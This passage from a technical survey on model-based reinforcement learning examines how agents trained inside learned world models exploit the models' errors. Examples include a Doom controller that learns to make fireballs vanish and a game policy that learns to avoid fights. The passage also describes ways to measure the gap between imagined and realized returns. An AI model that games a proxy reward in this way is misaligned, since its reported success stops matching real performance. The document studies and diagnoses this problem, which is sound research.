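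| Function optimized | Model error | Shortfall from the best distance |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 16.85 |
| ReLU network | 0.71 | 16.05 |
| SimNorm network | 1.13 | 3.47 |

The less accurate network led to a much better throw because the ReLU network had a local optimum near the start, where the optimizer stopped. This is a failure of optimization rather than exploitation of model errors, since the optimizer also got stuck on the true function. The mechanism is plausible, but one starting point on one curve is weak evidence.

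A second demonstration used a double pendulum, a chaotic system in which tiny differences in starting position grow quickly. Over 100 samples, the policy gradients computed through learned models varied less than those computed through the true dynamics. They also had a higher signal-to-noise ratio, the squared average of the gradient divided by its variance. A model trained to predict 16 steps ahead kept this advantage for longer rollouts than one trained to predict 3 steps ahead. The ratio doesn't measure bias because it doesn't include the true gradient, so a model whose gradients all pointed in the same wrong direction would still have a high ratio.

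The main experiments used five simulated bodies, from a hopper to a humanoid with 152 muscle controls, with ten training runs on each. PWM earned more reward overall than both SHAC, which backpropagates through the simulator's own equations, and TD-MPC2 with its planner. However, PWM did not scale well to the 152-control humanoid. When Georgiev and colleagues made the hopper's contact with the ground stiffer and more realistic, SHAC's reward fell by 48 percent while PWM's hardly changed. This agrees with the theory that a smooth approximation of a hard contact can give more useful gradients than the exact physics.

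The comparison with Dreamer 3, one of the baselines, does not isolate the effect of using REINFORCE instead of backpropagation, because Dreamer 3 learns its world model by reconstructing observations, which PWM does not do, and the two agents also train their critics differently.

On a larger benchmark of 80 tasks, Georgiev and colleagues trained one world model of 48 million parameters on recorded data and then a separate actor for each task. Each actor trained in under ten minutes, with no new experience, and earned up to 27 percent more reward than TD-MPC2, even though TD-MPC2 searches at every step. The recordings came from TD-MPC2's own training runs, with 40,000 or 120,000 trajectories per task, so they probably contained both clumsy and skilled behaviour. Such broad data leaves fewer unfamiliar states for an actor to reach, which may be why PWM did not need a behavioural prior.

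Two ablations test the claim about smoothness more directly, with differing results. On a four-legged ant, Georgiev and colleagues trained three world models with increasing amounts of smoothing. The smoother models had higher prediction loss but produced better policies. In the other ablation, they trained the same kind of model for 50,000, 100,000 or 250,000 steps, froze it, and trained an actor inside it. PWM needed the better-trained models to reach high reward. Lower prediction loss therefore helped when it came from longer training, but not when it came from less smoothing.

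The ant ablation may show actors exploiting model errors. Actors trained in the rougher models improved faster for the first million steps, then levelled off at a lower reward. This would happen if the actors had run out of real improvements and begun to raise only their imagined return, but also if their gradients had become too noisy to follow. Georgiev and colleagues plotted the reward and the model loss but not the imagined return, which could have helped to separate the two explanations.

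### Real trajectories with learned slopes

Pathwise training in imagination uses the learned model twice, first to generate the rollout and then to differentiate it. *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation* (Amigo, Khorrambakht et al., 2025) introduces DMO, which generates each rollout in an accurate physics simulator and uses the learned model only for the backward pass. The idea goes back to SVG(∞), which took derivatives along real trajectories, and Amigo and colleagues point out that SAC-SVG did not adopt it.

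DMO takes every derivative at a state that the simulator reached, which removes the drift term, $\hat B_t\,(\hat P_t - P_t)$, from Chen's rule for the gradient error. Only the errors in the model's Jacobians remain, and they can still multiply over a long rollout. The rewards and the critic's training data also come from the simulator, so an actor cannot collect reward that exists only in a reward predictor.

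Amigo and colleagues added this procedure to three existing pathwise algorithms and tested it on eight control problems, including a robot hand, humanoids and a four-legged robot. After 4 million simulated steps, DMO earned higher reward than PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, did after 160 million steps and soft actor-critic did after 40 million. It also took up to 20 percent less time to train. The policies worked on a real four-legged robot.

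The most informative baseline is the agent of Clavera and colleagues, which generates its rollouts in the learned model. Amigo and colleagues modernized it and gave it the same critic training as DMO, but DMO did better with the same 4 million steps. The main remaining difference is where the rollouts come from, so the result suggests that drift in imagined states lowered the older agent's reward. The older agent may not have been exploiting the drift, though, because an actor can do badly in drifted states without any rise in imagined return if the slopes there are irrelevant to the real task.

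DMO needs a simulator for every step of every rollout, so it does not train in imagination in Dreamer's sense. However, its actor still learns quickly with learned slopes but without learned states or rewards, so slopes from a learned model can evidently be good enough when the states are right.

### What a swap would need to measure

The swaps described here mostly compare scores: points in a game or reward in a simulator. A score is the realized return, only one of the two quantities that define the return gap. The same drop in score can come from an estimator that fails to optimize or from one that optimizes the wrong thing too well. An experiment that replaced REINFORCE with the pathwise gradient inside one frozen world model could separate these cases if it recorded the imagined return as well:

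| Imagined return after the swap | Realized return after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | The pathwise gradient optimizes poorly, from bias, noise or local optima |
| Higher | Lower | The actor exploits errors in the model or critic |
| Higher | Higher | The pathwise gradient optimizes better, and the errors have not yet outweighed the gains |

Each actor would need its own critic, trained by the same procedure, because a critic learns the value of a particular actor's policy. The actors should also be compared at equal imagined return rather than after an equal number of updates. Otherwise, the faster optimizer may appear to exploit model errors more only because it has reached a higher imagined return.

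The frozen-model ablation by Georgiev and colleagues included most of this setup. They held the world model fixed and compared PWM's actor with the actor of TD-MPC2 without its planner, which follows the gradient of a critic and does not differentiate the dynamics. PWM's actor needed fewer updates to reach high reward. They measured only the reward, although PWM's training code also computes an estimate of the imagined return at every update, as the actor loss.

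## Measurements of imagined against realized returns

The gradient swaps mostly reported realized returns. Measuring the return gap also takes the imagined return of the same policy π:

$$\Delta(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

where $\hat J$ is the average imagined return and $J$ the average realized return from the same starting states. A positive gap means that the learned networks overrate the policy. Unlike the world model's training loss, the gap counts prediction errors only as far as they change the return.

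### How to measure it

For the simulated walker, the measurement goes as follows:

1. Freeze the actor, the world model and the critic.
2. Draw a few hundred starting states from real episodes. For each one, save the latent state and the full state of the physics program.
3. From each latent state, generate imagined rollouts with the actor and compute their lambda-returns.
4. Reset the physics program to each saved state, let the same actor play on to the end of the episode, and add up the real rewards with the same discount.
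5. Average both numbers over the starting states and subtract.

Nobody can reset a physical robot to an exact state, so the starting states can be those the robot visits during an ordinary episode. The realized return from each state is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it.

Some gaps between imagined and realized returns come from how the returns are counted. Suppose every episode stops at step 1,000, but the critic, with a discount of 0.997, estimates returns as if the walker would continue forever. From a start at step 900, the remaining 100 steps yield about 26 percent of the discounted return of a walker that never stops. The critic then seems to overestimate the state's value almost fourfold, even if it predicts the walking itself perfectly.

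Imagined rollouts can also continue past the predicted end of an episode. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), an agent scored imagined trajectories to choose which ones its actor should copy. Episodes lasted about 10 steps and rollouts 15, so 99.7 percent of the rollouts reached a predicted ending before their last step. The world model could tell endings from other states almost perfectly, but the scoring formula still added reward and a critic value from states after the ending, on which the world model had never trained.

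The imagined and realized returns must also come from the same policy. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares critics' estimates with true discounted returns at the end of training. When the agent MR.Q acted with a planner instead of its learned policy, its critic overestimated returns in nearly every environment. The critic was trained to evaluate the learned policy, but the true returns came from the planner, so the measured error combines the critic's mistakes with the difference between the two policies' returns.

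### Splitting the gap by source

Suppose a 15-step rollout has an imagined return of 50, made up of 10 in predicted rewards and 40 from the critic's value at the end, both discounted. The real walker earns 9 over the same 15 steps and 31 afterwards, so the imagined return is 10 too high. The predicted rewards account for 1 of that gap and the critic for 9. A lambda-return averages over several points where the critic's value takes over from predicted rewards, and the same weights apply to the real rewards before and after each point.

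The 9 is not all the critic's fault, because the critic judged the state at the end of the imagined rollout, which the real walker may never have reached. Running the reward predictor and the critic on the real trajectory separates the two effects. With invented numbers for that middle row:

| | Reward over 15 steps | Value after step 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned networks on the imagined rollout | 10 | 40 |
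| Learned networks on the real trajectory | 9.4 | 33 |
| Real environment | 9 | 31 |

Of the gap in value, 2 comes from the critic overrating real states and 7 from the rollout drifting to states with a higher predicted value. Of the gap in reward, 0.4 comes from the reward predictor and 0.6 from drift. These two measured parts of the reward gap correspond to the separate reward and dynamics errors in the bound by Timor and colleagues. The critic's error of 2 may also come from the world model, since a Dreamer-style critic learns from imagined returns.

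The imagination horizon affects how much of the error in an imagined return comes from the world model and how much from the critic, because it sets when the critic takes over. Gupta and Lee (2026), in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, vary this point in their version of Dreamer 3 by attaching a gate to each imagined state that controls how much further the return runs before the critic takes over. In the first Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues found that adding a critic made the agent less sensitive to horizon length, so changing the horizon may shift error from one network to the other without changing the score.

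### Splitting the gap by step

The error can also be concentrated in a few steps of a rollout. In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) tested three released families of world models that generate Atari frames. They paired each 60-step imagined rollout with a real one with the same start and recorded actions. A separate frozen network identified rewards and game endings in both. They then replaced a few imagined frames with the real ones and measured how much of the error in the return disappeared.

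Replacing the generated frames around real rewards and game endings with real frames removed a median of 70 percent of the error. Replacing the same number of random steps removed 17 percent, and replacing the steps with the largest pixel error removed 15 percent. The models generated frames at rewarding moments about as accurately as other frames, but predicted the reward there incorrectly. With the model DIAMOND on the game *Freeway*, replacing an average of 2.8 of 60 steps with real frames removed 69 percent of the error.

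A world model can miss rewards or invent them, and the two errors affect an actor differently. A missed reward lowers the imagined return of good play, so the actor has less reason to learn it. On *Freeway*, a deterministic model that Liu and Tang trained themselves reproduced only 9 percent of the rewards on time, while a diffusion model trained on the same data reproduced 94 percent. On *Boxing*, DIAMOND invented rewards, imagining an average return of 6.67 where the true average was 2.31. Using real frames at the true reward events removed only 12 percent of this error, while using them everywhere else removed 72 percent. Most of the surplus reward therefore came when no reward event had occurred, and an actor could learn to collect it. Liu and Tang replayed recorded actions and did not train an actor against the models, so they did not test whether an actor would exploit these errors.

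### What the number can miss

A large gap between imagined and realized returns can be harmless. If no episode ends early, a reward predictor that overestimates every reward by the same amount gives every policy the same gap and doesn't change which one ranks best.

An optimizer can choose the wrong policy even when imagined and realized returns are close. For example, if a short stride has a realized return of 40 and an imagined return of 39, and a long stride has a realized return of 39 and an imagined return of 40, the optimizer picks the long stride, which is worse, although each gap is only 1. Such reversals are nearly unavoidable in theory, so it helps to measure several policies and compare their order as well as their gaps. In one state of *Ms. Pac-Man*, Liu and Tang had three models score the same eight plans. One model gave its highest score to the plan that was truly best, another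 gave its highest score to a different plan, and DIAMOND gave all eight the same score. A small gap can also hide large errors that cancel, for example when predicted rewards are 9 too high and the critic is 9 too low.

The measured gap between imagined and realized returns also depends on the starting states. If they come from the data that trained the world model, the first imagined steps will be about as accurate as they ever are, and the gap will look small. New episodes from the current actor, not yet used to train the world model, give a fairer sample.

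### Optimizing against a frozen model

A single gap doesn't show whether the actor caused it. The control is to freeze the world model, continue to train the actor and its critic in it, and measure both returns at intervals. An invented run for the walker might give:

| Actor updates | Imagined return | Realized return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 58 | 43 | 15 |

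The initial gap between imagined and realized return comes from the model's ordinary error. During the first 1,000 updates the gap doubles, but the walker's realized return also rises. Afterwards the imagined return rises by 8 while the realized return falls by 3, because the actor is exploiting the model's errors. A uniform bias would have kept the gap near 2. If the world model had kept learning from new episodes, its improvement could have masked the actor's effect on the gap.

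The critic needs further training to match the current actor before each measurement. *Imagined Value Gradients* (2019) notes that a one-step estimate of the return becomes biased as soon as the actor changes, because the critic still estimates the value of the earlier policy. After an actor improves, its imagined return can therefore be lower than its realized return for a while.

The gap between imagined and realized returns may also widen because a better actor reaches states missing from the recorded data. If training doesn't select among the errors in those states, imagined returns should be too high in some and too low in others. Imagined returns that increasingly exceed realized ones therefore suggest that training is selecting for overestimates. The evidence would be stronger if a second policy, equally far from the recorded data but trained without this model, did not show the same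 trend.

### The monsters that never fire

The best-known measurement predates Dreamer and comes from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent on a scenario from the shooting game *Doom* in which monsters across a room throw fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Their world model learned from 10,000 episodes of random play to predict the next latent state and whether the agent would die. The controller, a single linear layer, was then trained entirely inside the model.

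An evolutionary algorithm optimized the controller's weights, so training used no critic and no gradients through the model. The score counts only the steps until death, so it needed no reward predictor. Any gap between imagined and realized returns must therefore come from the predicted dynamics and the predicted deaths.

In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the monsters in the model from firing a single fireball during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent moved so that it vanished. This does not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a controller can find a policy that does well in the model but fails in reality, usually because it visits states far from the training data. They add that the controller could read the network's hidden state, which is like reading the game engine's memory, and so could look for movements that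 manipulate that state. Dreamer's actor also takes the world model's memory as input.

They then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the model uses when it samples the next latent state, and trained a controller at each value:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
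| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, and the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better. The temperatures that give the highest scores in the model give the lowest scores in the real game, so the model score can't be used to choose the temperature.

The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation than the largest gap in this table, because they depended on how the agent moved, though they were reported without a count. The largest gap occurred at a temperature of 0.10. A longer text of the same work, *World Models* (2018, not the 2026 survey of that name), explains that at this temperature the model is almost deterministic and never jumps to the outcome in which a monster fires, whatever the agent does. Every controller then survives, so evolution has no basis for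 choosing among them. The controller didn't need to discover the error, because it applied everywhere.

At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the actual game, and the controller got its highest score in the actual game. The gap between predicted and actual scores was smallest at 1.30, but that controller scored 339 points less in the actual game. A gap near zero therefore shows that the predicted score is accurate, but not that the policy is good.

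### The same policy in the model and in the simulator

Model-based policy optimization, or MBPO, trains a soft actor-critic agent on short rollouts from an ensemble of learned models. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *When to Trust Your Model*, first tried to guarantee that improvement in the model carries over to reality. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's error on the states of the policy that collected the data, $\epsilon_\pi$ the largest difference in action probabilities between that policy and the current one, and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. Then

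$$J(\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi) - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

With rewards up to 1, a discount of 0.99 and both errors at 0.01, the bracket equals 598. No return can exceed 100, so no achievable gain in imagined return would be large enough to guarantee a gain in real return.

Short rollouts that branch off from recorded states allow a tighter statement. If $k$ is their length and $\epsilon_{m'}$ the model's error on the current policy's states, the possible shortfall is

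$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[k\,\epsilon_{m'} + \frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi\right]$$

Going from no model steps to one raises the first term in the bracket by $\epsilon_{m'}$ and lowers the second by $\epsilon_\pi$. The step therefore improves the guarantee only if the model's error on the current policy's states is smaller than the change in the policy. Without a measurement of that error, Janner and colleagues could only assume it could be up to $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$, which is always larger than $\epsilon_\pi$, so the guarantee was strongest with no model steps.

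They therefore measured the error by training a model on one policy's data, then continuing to optimize the policy without retraining the model and recording the model's loss on every intermediate policy. The loss grew as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had been trained on more data. This experiment resembles the frozen-model control but measures prediction loss instead of return.

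Janner and colleagues ran a policy trained to control a one-legged hopper in both the learned model and the real simulator, and its cumulative returns in the two were highly correlated. Across their environments, returns in the model tended to be lower than returns in the simulator. They conclude that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the training rollouts are short enough.

The evidence is good for that agent, but its scope is limited. The test policy came from a run in which the model kept learning from the policy's own experience. The comparison adds up rewards along long rollouts, so it doesn't test the critic. A model that underestimates the return of every policy can still rank two of them wrongly. Randomness may be one reason for the underestimate, as in the *Doom* model. When Janner and colleagues replayed one 450-step hopping sequence in the model 1,000 times, the predictions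 spread out until the regular rhythm of the hops was hard to recognize, and a hopper that loses its rhythm earns less reward.

The length of the training rollouts clearly affected results on the hopper. The best schedule increased the length from 1 step to 15 during training, and a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on them gave worse results than training on shorter ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

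Spieler and Behnke (2026) made a similar comparison in an appendix to *Dream-MPC*, whose agent refines a policy's proposed actions by gradient ascent in the world model at each step. On a task where a two-link pendulum must swing itself upright, they compared predicted with actual returns over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. They found the differences "quite small" and took this as a sign that the policy may not exploit the model, crediting a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. The result is hard to extend to other tasks because the agent averaged only 147 of a possible 1,000 points on this one, and low returns leave little room for a large difference. They also did not freeze the model while optimizing.

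### A ten-hero game in which the imagined scores hid a collapse

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) used far longer rollouts and got very different results. In its game, two teams of five heroes fight on a map with 206 units and towers to destroy, for up to 6,000 time steps, called ticks. A small world model predicts the state of every unit. The policy controls one team and learns by PPO in imagined episodes of 1,400 ticks, almost ninety times the length of Dreamer 3's rollouts. Real games against a fixed opponent are used to train the world model and to check the policy, but not to compute the policy's gradients.

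In two runs, whose learning rates differed sixfold, the policy rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games and then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates. The same happened after each restart, and the two runs needed nine restarts between them. Inside the model, training seemed to make steady progress. Kieto calculated how closely several quantities followed the number of real wins during the collapse of the slower run:

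| Quantity | Correlation with real wins |
|---|---|
| Imagined reward | 0.23 |
| Imagined experience points | 0.29 |
| Imagined deaths | 0.16 |
| Imagined towers taken | −0.10 |
| Randomness of the policy | −0.37 |
| Real kills | 0.84 |
| Real deaths | 0.82 |

Real kills, deaths and wins all fell, and games ran to the time limit. The policy was learning to stop fighting. Kieto attributes this to the world model giving too much experience for safe play and the reward function penalizing deaths, which made avoiding fights look good in imagination. Someone who tracked only real deaths could have mistaken their decline for progress.

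This is the pattern that defines exploitation, but Kieto compares imagined reward with real wins, which have different units, so subtracting one from the other can't give a return gap. The claim that exploitation is "invisible from inside the dream" is slightly stronger than the test supports, because none of the imagined quantities Kieto tracked measures the model's uncertainty, for example through the disagreement among several world models trained on the same data.

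Kieto ended the collapses by removing the penalty for deaths and penalizing the policy for departing from the version that had done best in real games so far. In short runs from one starting policy, with one run per variant, removing only the penalty for deaths delayed the collapse by about ten updates, and penalizing departures from the best version prevented it.

New real data also repaired the world model. Before the repair, the model had been good on the games that trained it, where it predicted towers to fall at the right rate. Kieto then collected 100 games of the final policy, which none of the models had seen, and ran each model forward from many points in them:

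| World model | Error in hero position after 200 ticks | Error in tower health after 200 ticks | Predicted tower falls per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 22.8 | 87.0 | 1.79 |
| After one round of new games | 13.6 | 64.0 | 1.27 |
| After continuous new games | 9.7 | 42.7 | 1.16 |
| Prediction that nothing changes | 28.5 | 48.8 | – |

On the policy's own games, the original model overpredicted the number of falling towers by 79 percent, and its forecast of tower health was less accurate than assuming no change. Measuring the gap on the old games would not have revealed these errors. In the continuous procedure, a quarter of each training batch came from the policy's hundred most recent games, so the new data covered the situations the policy was entering.

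To measure the effect of the repair, Kieto froze the original model and the repaired one and trained the same policy in each for 40 updates, with two runs per model. The policy won 53 percent of its games before training, 49.0 percent after training in the original model, and 58.2 percent after training in the repaired one. The difference between the two trained policies was 9.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from 3.5 to 14.7. Since only the model differed, its errors must account for the difference. Win rates alone can't show whether the policy trained in the original model exploited those errors or merely failed to learn from that model.

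The repaired model still produced only 17 percent as many stuns as the real game and 42 percent as many hero deaths, though towers fell at about the right rate. The final policy destroys more towers than its opponent's network does when that network plays the same side, but it loses 3.3 heroes for each one it kills and seldom stuns an enemy before a kill. Kieto infers that the policy plays better in the parts of the game that the model simulates more accurately, but says this still needs to be tested by experiment. The policy played in much the same style before the continuous repair began, which counts against the inference.

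Real returns can also be overstated. Kieto chose among many versions of the policy by their results in real games, which favours lucky versions. One policy won 45 percent of the games used for choosing but 34 percent of the games set aside for reporting. The final policy won 70.2 percent of 600 set-aside games, all played from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, where the opponent's own network also never wins. The selection took about 38,000 real games. Kieto suggests that counting kills and deaths in a few real games per update could replace most of them.

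## A learned policy and a planner given the same model

The controller that Ha and Schmidhuber evolved and the policy that Kieto trained were both amortized, whereas a decision-time planner with the same flawed models would have searched those models again at every step. The theorem on what an optimizer can lose sets the same limit for every method that reaches the best imagined return, so it doesn't show whether the policy or the planner is safer. In practice neither reaches that return, and their relative safety depends on which model errors each one finds and how often it acts on them.

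### One network for many states

There is a good argument that an actor should exploit a model's errors less than a planner does. The actor has a limited number of weights and must choose actions for every state the walker visits. To use an error that occurs in only one state, training would have to change weights that also set the torques in many other states, which would probably lower the imagined return there. Errors peculiar to single states therefore tend to cancel out in the actor's updates. A planner searches for one state at a time, so it can choose an action that looks good only in that state.

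A learned actor can be more vulnerable than a planner to model errors that many states share. These errors push the actor's weights in the same direction in update after update, and training can include billions of imagined steps. The actor then acts on the error wherever it occurs, while a planner replans from each real observation and benefits as soon as new data removes the error from the world model.

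The kind of model error matters a lot, as a small example shows. Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the best action earns a reward of 1. The model predicts every reward correctly except in a false peak, an interval covering 1 percent of the range, where it predicts 2 and the real reward is 0. A planner tries $N$ random actions and executes the one with the highest predicted reward, so it earns 0 whenever at least one of them lands in the peak, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$. The simplest actor gives the same action in every state.

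| Method | States with the wrong action, if the peak moves from state to state | States with the wrong action, if the peak stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, 64 random actions | 47% | 47% |
| Planner, 1,000 random actions | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Fixed action | 1% | 100% once training has found the peak |

The moving peak hardly affects the fixed action because it raises every action's average predicted reward only slightly. The best action averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01 across states, and an action that really earns 0.5 averages 0.515, so training still selects the best one. If the peak stays put, the actions inside it average 2, and training selects one of those instead. The planner gets the same average real reward whether or not the peak moves. More search lowers that reward, from about 0.53 with 64 tries to almost 0 with 1,000.

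A real actor falls between the two columns because a network can change its action with the state. If the peak shifts smoothly as the walker leans forward, the actor can learn to follow it. Errors in learned networks may often have this smooth form. Hafner and colleagues built the first Dreamer's reward predictor, critic and actor with three layers of 300 units each, and all three take the latent state as input. An actor of that size can probably track many of the other two networks' errors, which weakens the argument that one network cannot fit them.

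Random search also becomes less likely to find the false peak as actions gain dimensions. If the peak covers 1 percent of the range of each of six torques, a random action lands in it about once in a trillion tries. A search that follows the model's slopes could still reach it if the slopes around it lead there.

An actor absorbs the model's errors during training, whereas a planner encounters them while acting. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) found that deliberate tampering with a world model also affects the two through different mechanisms.

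### How much search each method does

Training an actor involves more optimization than planning in total, but not per decision. Spieler and Behnke count 120,000 predicted steps for each decision by PlaNet, from 10 rounds of 1,000 action sequences with 12 steps each. The first Dreamer's settings imply about 7,500 per decision during training, a sixteenth as many. Each update imagines 15 steps from 2,500 recorded states, and 100 updates follow each new episode, which makes 3.75 million predicted steps. An episode has 500 decisions, because the agent repeats each action once.

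PlaNet, however, keeps nothing from one search to the next, while Dreamer's updates all change the same weights. Those updates use about 19 billion imagined steps over 5 million environment steps. The world model also keeps training on new data, which may correct an error before the actor has fully learned to exploit it. The actor therefore has the best chance of learning to exploit errors that persist through many versions of the model.

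The return gap is also harder to measure for a planner than for an actor. The predicted return of a planner's best plan assumes a fixed sequence of actions, but the planner executes only the first action and then searches again. A fair comparison would require running the planner inside the world model, with a new search at every imagined step. For PlaNet, a single imagined rollout of 15 steps would take 1.8 million model evaluations, compared with 15 for an actor. This amount of computation may be one reason why the studies that compare actors with planners mostly report scores. None of the studies discussed here measured the return gap of both an actor and a planner in one frozen world model.

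### Dreamer against PlaNet

The best-known comparison is between the first Dreamer and PlaNet. Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer averaged 823 points across 20 visual control tasks, while PlaNet averaged 332. Dreamer also trained faster, taking about 3 hours per million steps compared with about 11 for PlaNet.

This result compares only scores, and the agents differ in more than how they choose actions. PlaNet has no critic to estimate rewards beyond its planning horizon. Each agent also collected its own data, so the two world models had the same design but different weights.

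Hafner and colleagues showed how much the critic matters by varying the imagination horizon for Dreamer, PlaNet and a third agent. The third agent was an actor that learned in imagination without a critic, maximizing only the predicted rewards within the horizon. With its critic, Dreamer did well even at short horizons. The other two agents were short-sighted, succeeding at tasks that mostly require quick reactions, such as the walker tasks, but not at tasks where an action is rewarded much later, such as swinging up a two-link pendulum or making a one-legged hopper hop. At a horizon of 20 steps, Dreamer beat both on 16 of the 20 tasks and tied on the other 4.

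Much of the 491-point difference between Dreamer and PlaNet therefore seems to come from the critic. Comparing PlaNet with the actor without a critic is closer to a test of amortization, but we can't tell from their scores which exploited the model more, since both were losing reward by ignoring what happens beyond their short horizons.

Hafner and colleagues note that earlier work often chose derivative-free optimizers to be robust to model errors. PlaNet uses one, the cross-entropy method, while Dreamer uses pathwise gradients. Dreamer's high score shows that any harm from optimizing a flawed model more strongly was smaller than the combined benefit of its critic and actor. Georgiev and colleagues later found similar evidence with PWM, whose actors outscored TD-MPC2's planner. Both methods used a critic and the same kind of world model, but the comparison again covered only rewards.

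### Adding search to a trained actor

An agent can also use both methods. *Dream and Search to Control* (Koul, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) keeps Dreamer's world model, actor and critic, and adds a search when the agent collects data. The simpler of its two searches draws 100 candidate actions from the actor and 50 uniformly at random. For each candidate, the world model predicts 10 steps, with the actor choosing every action after the first. The agent then takes the candidate with the highest lambda-return, plus exploration noise.

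Their other search is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures. It runs more simulations through branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. Since a torque can take infinitely many values, the tree can hold only a sample of them. In one version of the method, the search adds candidate actions to a state as it visits that state more often.

Koul and colleagues tested the agents on the same 20 tasks for 2 million environment steps, using direct readings of the body's state instead of images. Search generally improved the score for a given amount of experience and made results more consistent between runs. Tree search took much longer than the simpler method. They recorded scores and computing time but did not measure exploitation. They could guarantee an improvement only for a perfect model, but their results show that searching an imperfect one can help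 on balance.

They expected the improvement to come through the data. Better actions would produce less noisy experience, which would improve the model and then the actor. Search during data collection may also help correct the model. In the false-peak example, 50 uniform draws would include an action from the peak about 40 percent of the time, and the agent would record the failure. After training, the same search would lose the reward without correcting the model.

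Dream-MPC, the agent of Spieler and Behnke, does much less search. It takes five action sequences from the actor, with small random changes, and improves each by one step of gradient ascent on the imagined return. It then executes the first action of the best sequence. With Dreamer's 15-step horizon, this takes 75 model evaluations per decision. Spieler and Behnke compared it with other agents on four tasks with image input, with planning switched on during training as well:

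| Agent | Pendulum swing-up | Cheetah run | Hopper hop | Walker run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | 7 | 535 | 1 | 228 |
| Dreamer's actor alone | 134 | 751 | 182 | 575 |
| Cross-entropy search combined with a policy | 12 | 674 | 43 | 638 |
| Dream-MPC with Dreamer | 147 | 836 | 298 | 632 |

Dream-MPC beat the plain actor on all four tasks, while the cross-entropy search beat it on the walker but did worse on the other three. Heavy search may have found model errors that light search missed. But the agents also learned separate world models, and each had only three training runs. On the pendulum, Dream-MPC's 13-point lead over Dreamer means little because both had standard deviations of about 100 points. Scores also don't measure model error directly, and Spieler and Behnke compared predicted with actual returns only on the pendulum.

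Spieler and Behnke made a cleaner comparison by keeping the trained networks fixed and changing only how the agent acted. They used TD-MPC2 and BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2 whose policy learns by imitating its planner. The planner of these agents refines 512 action sequences of three steps, usually over six rounds, for 9,216 model evaluations per decision. Dream-MPC uses 15 on the same models. The table gives average scores over eight tasks per benchmark (the share of successful episodes for Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks):

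| Trained agent | Benchmark | Policy alone | Dream-MPC | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | DeepMind Control | 367 | 433 | 657 |
| TD-MPC2 | HumanoidBench | 224 | 379 | 761 |
| TD-MPC2 | Meta-World | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| BMPC | DeepMind Control | 706 | 725 | 711 |
| BMPC | HumanoidBench | 428 | 874 | 769 |
| BMPC | Meta-World | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

With TD-MPC2, more search gave a higher average on every benchmark. Its policy is weak by itself, so a search can find large real improvements even in an imperfect model. BMPC's policy is already good, and the full search did worse than the light one on all three benchmarks. On Meta-World, the full search also did worse than the policy alone, with the equivalent of 14 successful models out of 24, compared with 20 for the policy.

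The full search includes candidates from the policy and moves toward the candidates that score best in the model. When its real return is lower than the policy's, overestimates in the model or critic are a likely reason. Other explanations are possible, because there were only 24 models and Spieler and Behnke did not report predicted returns for these tasks. The HumanoidBench averages are also fragile because they depend heavily on one reaching task with scores in the thousands.

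Dream-MPC also differs from the full search in subtracting a penalty when the agent's critics disagree about a plan. Spieler and Behnke therefore added this penalty to the full search. BMPC then scored 712, 608 and 0.67 on the three benchmarks, still below Dream-MPC on each, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the advantage of light search. They also found that a longer horizon or more rounds of gradient ascent lowered Dream-MPC's score on some tasks, and suggested that an inaccurate model might be the cause.

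### Stronger optimizers find more errors

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), Boney, Di Palo and colleagues give direct evidence that planners exploit models. They compared the rewards a model predicted for a plan with the rewards the same actions earned in the real environment. They describe planning as an adversarial attack by the agent on its own model, and expect a more efficient optimizer to be more likely to find the model's weaknesses.

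In their first case, Boney and colleagues trained a recurrent network on about half a million steps from a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, recorded under conventional controllers. They then used 10,000 gradient steps to optimize the valve settings for the next 30 hours. The plan opened and closed the valves abruptly, the reactor's measurements departed far from the predicted ones, and the pressure exceeded its limit. A strong enough optimizer can therefore exploit model errors even when a task has only three controls and the model has plenty of training data.

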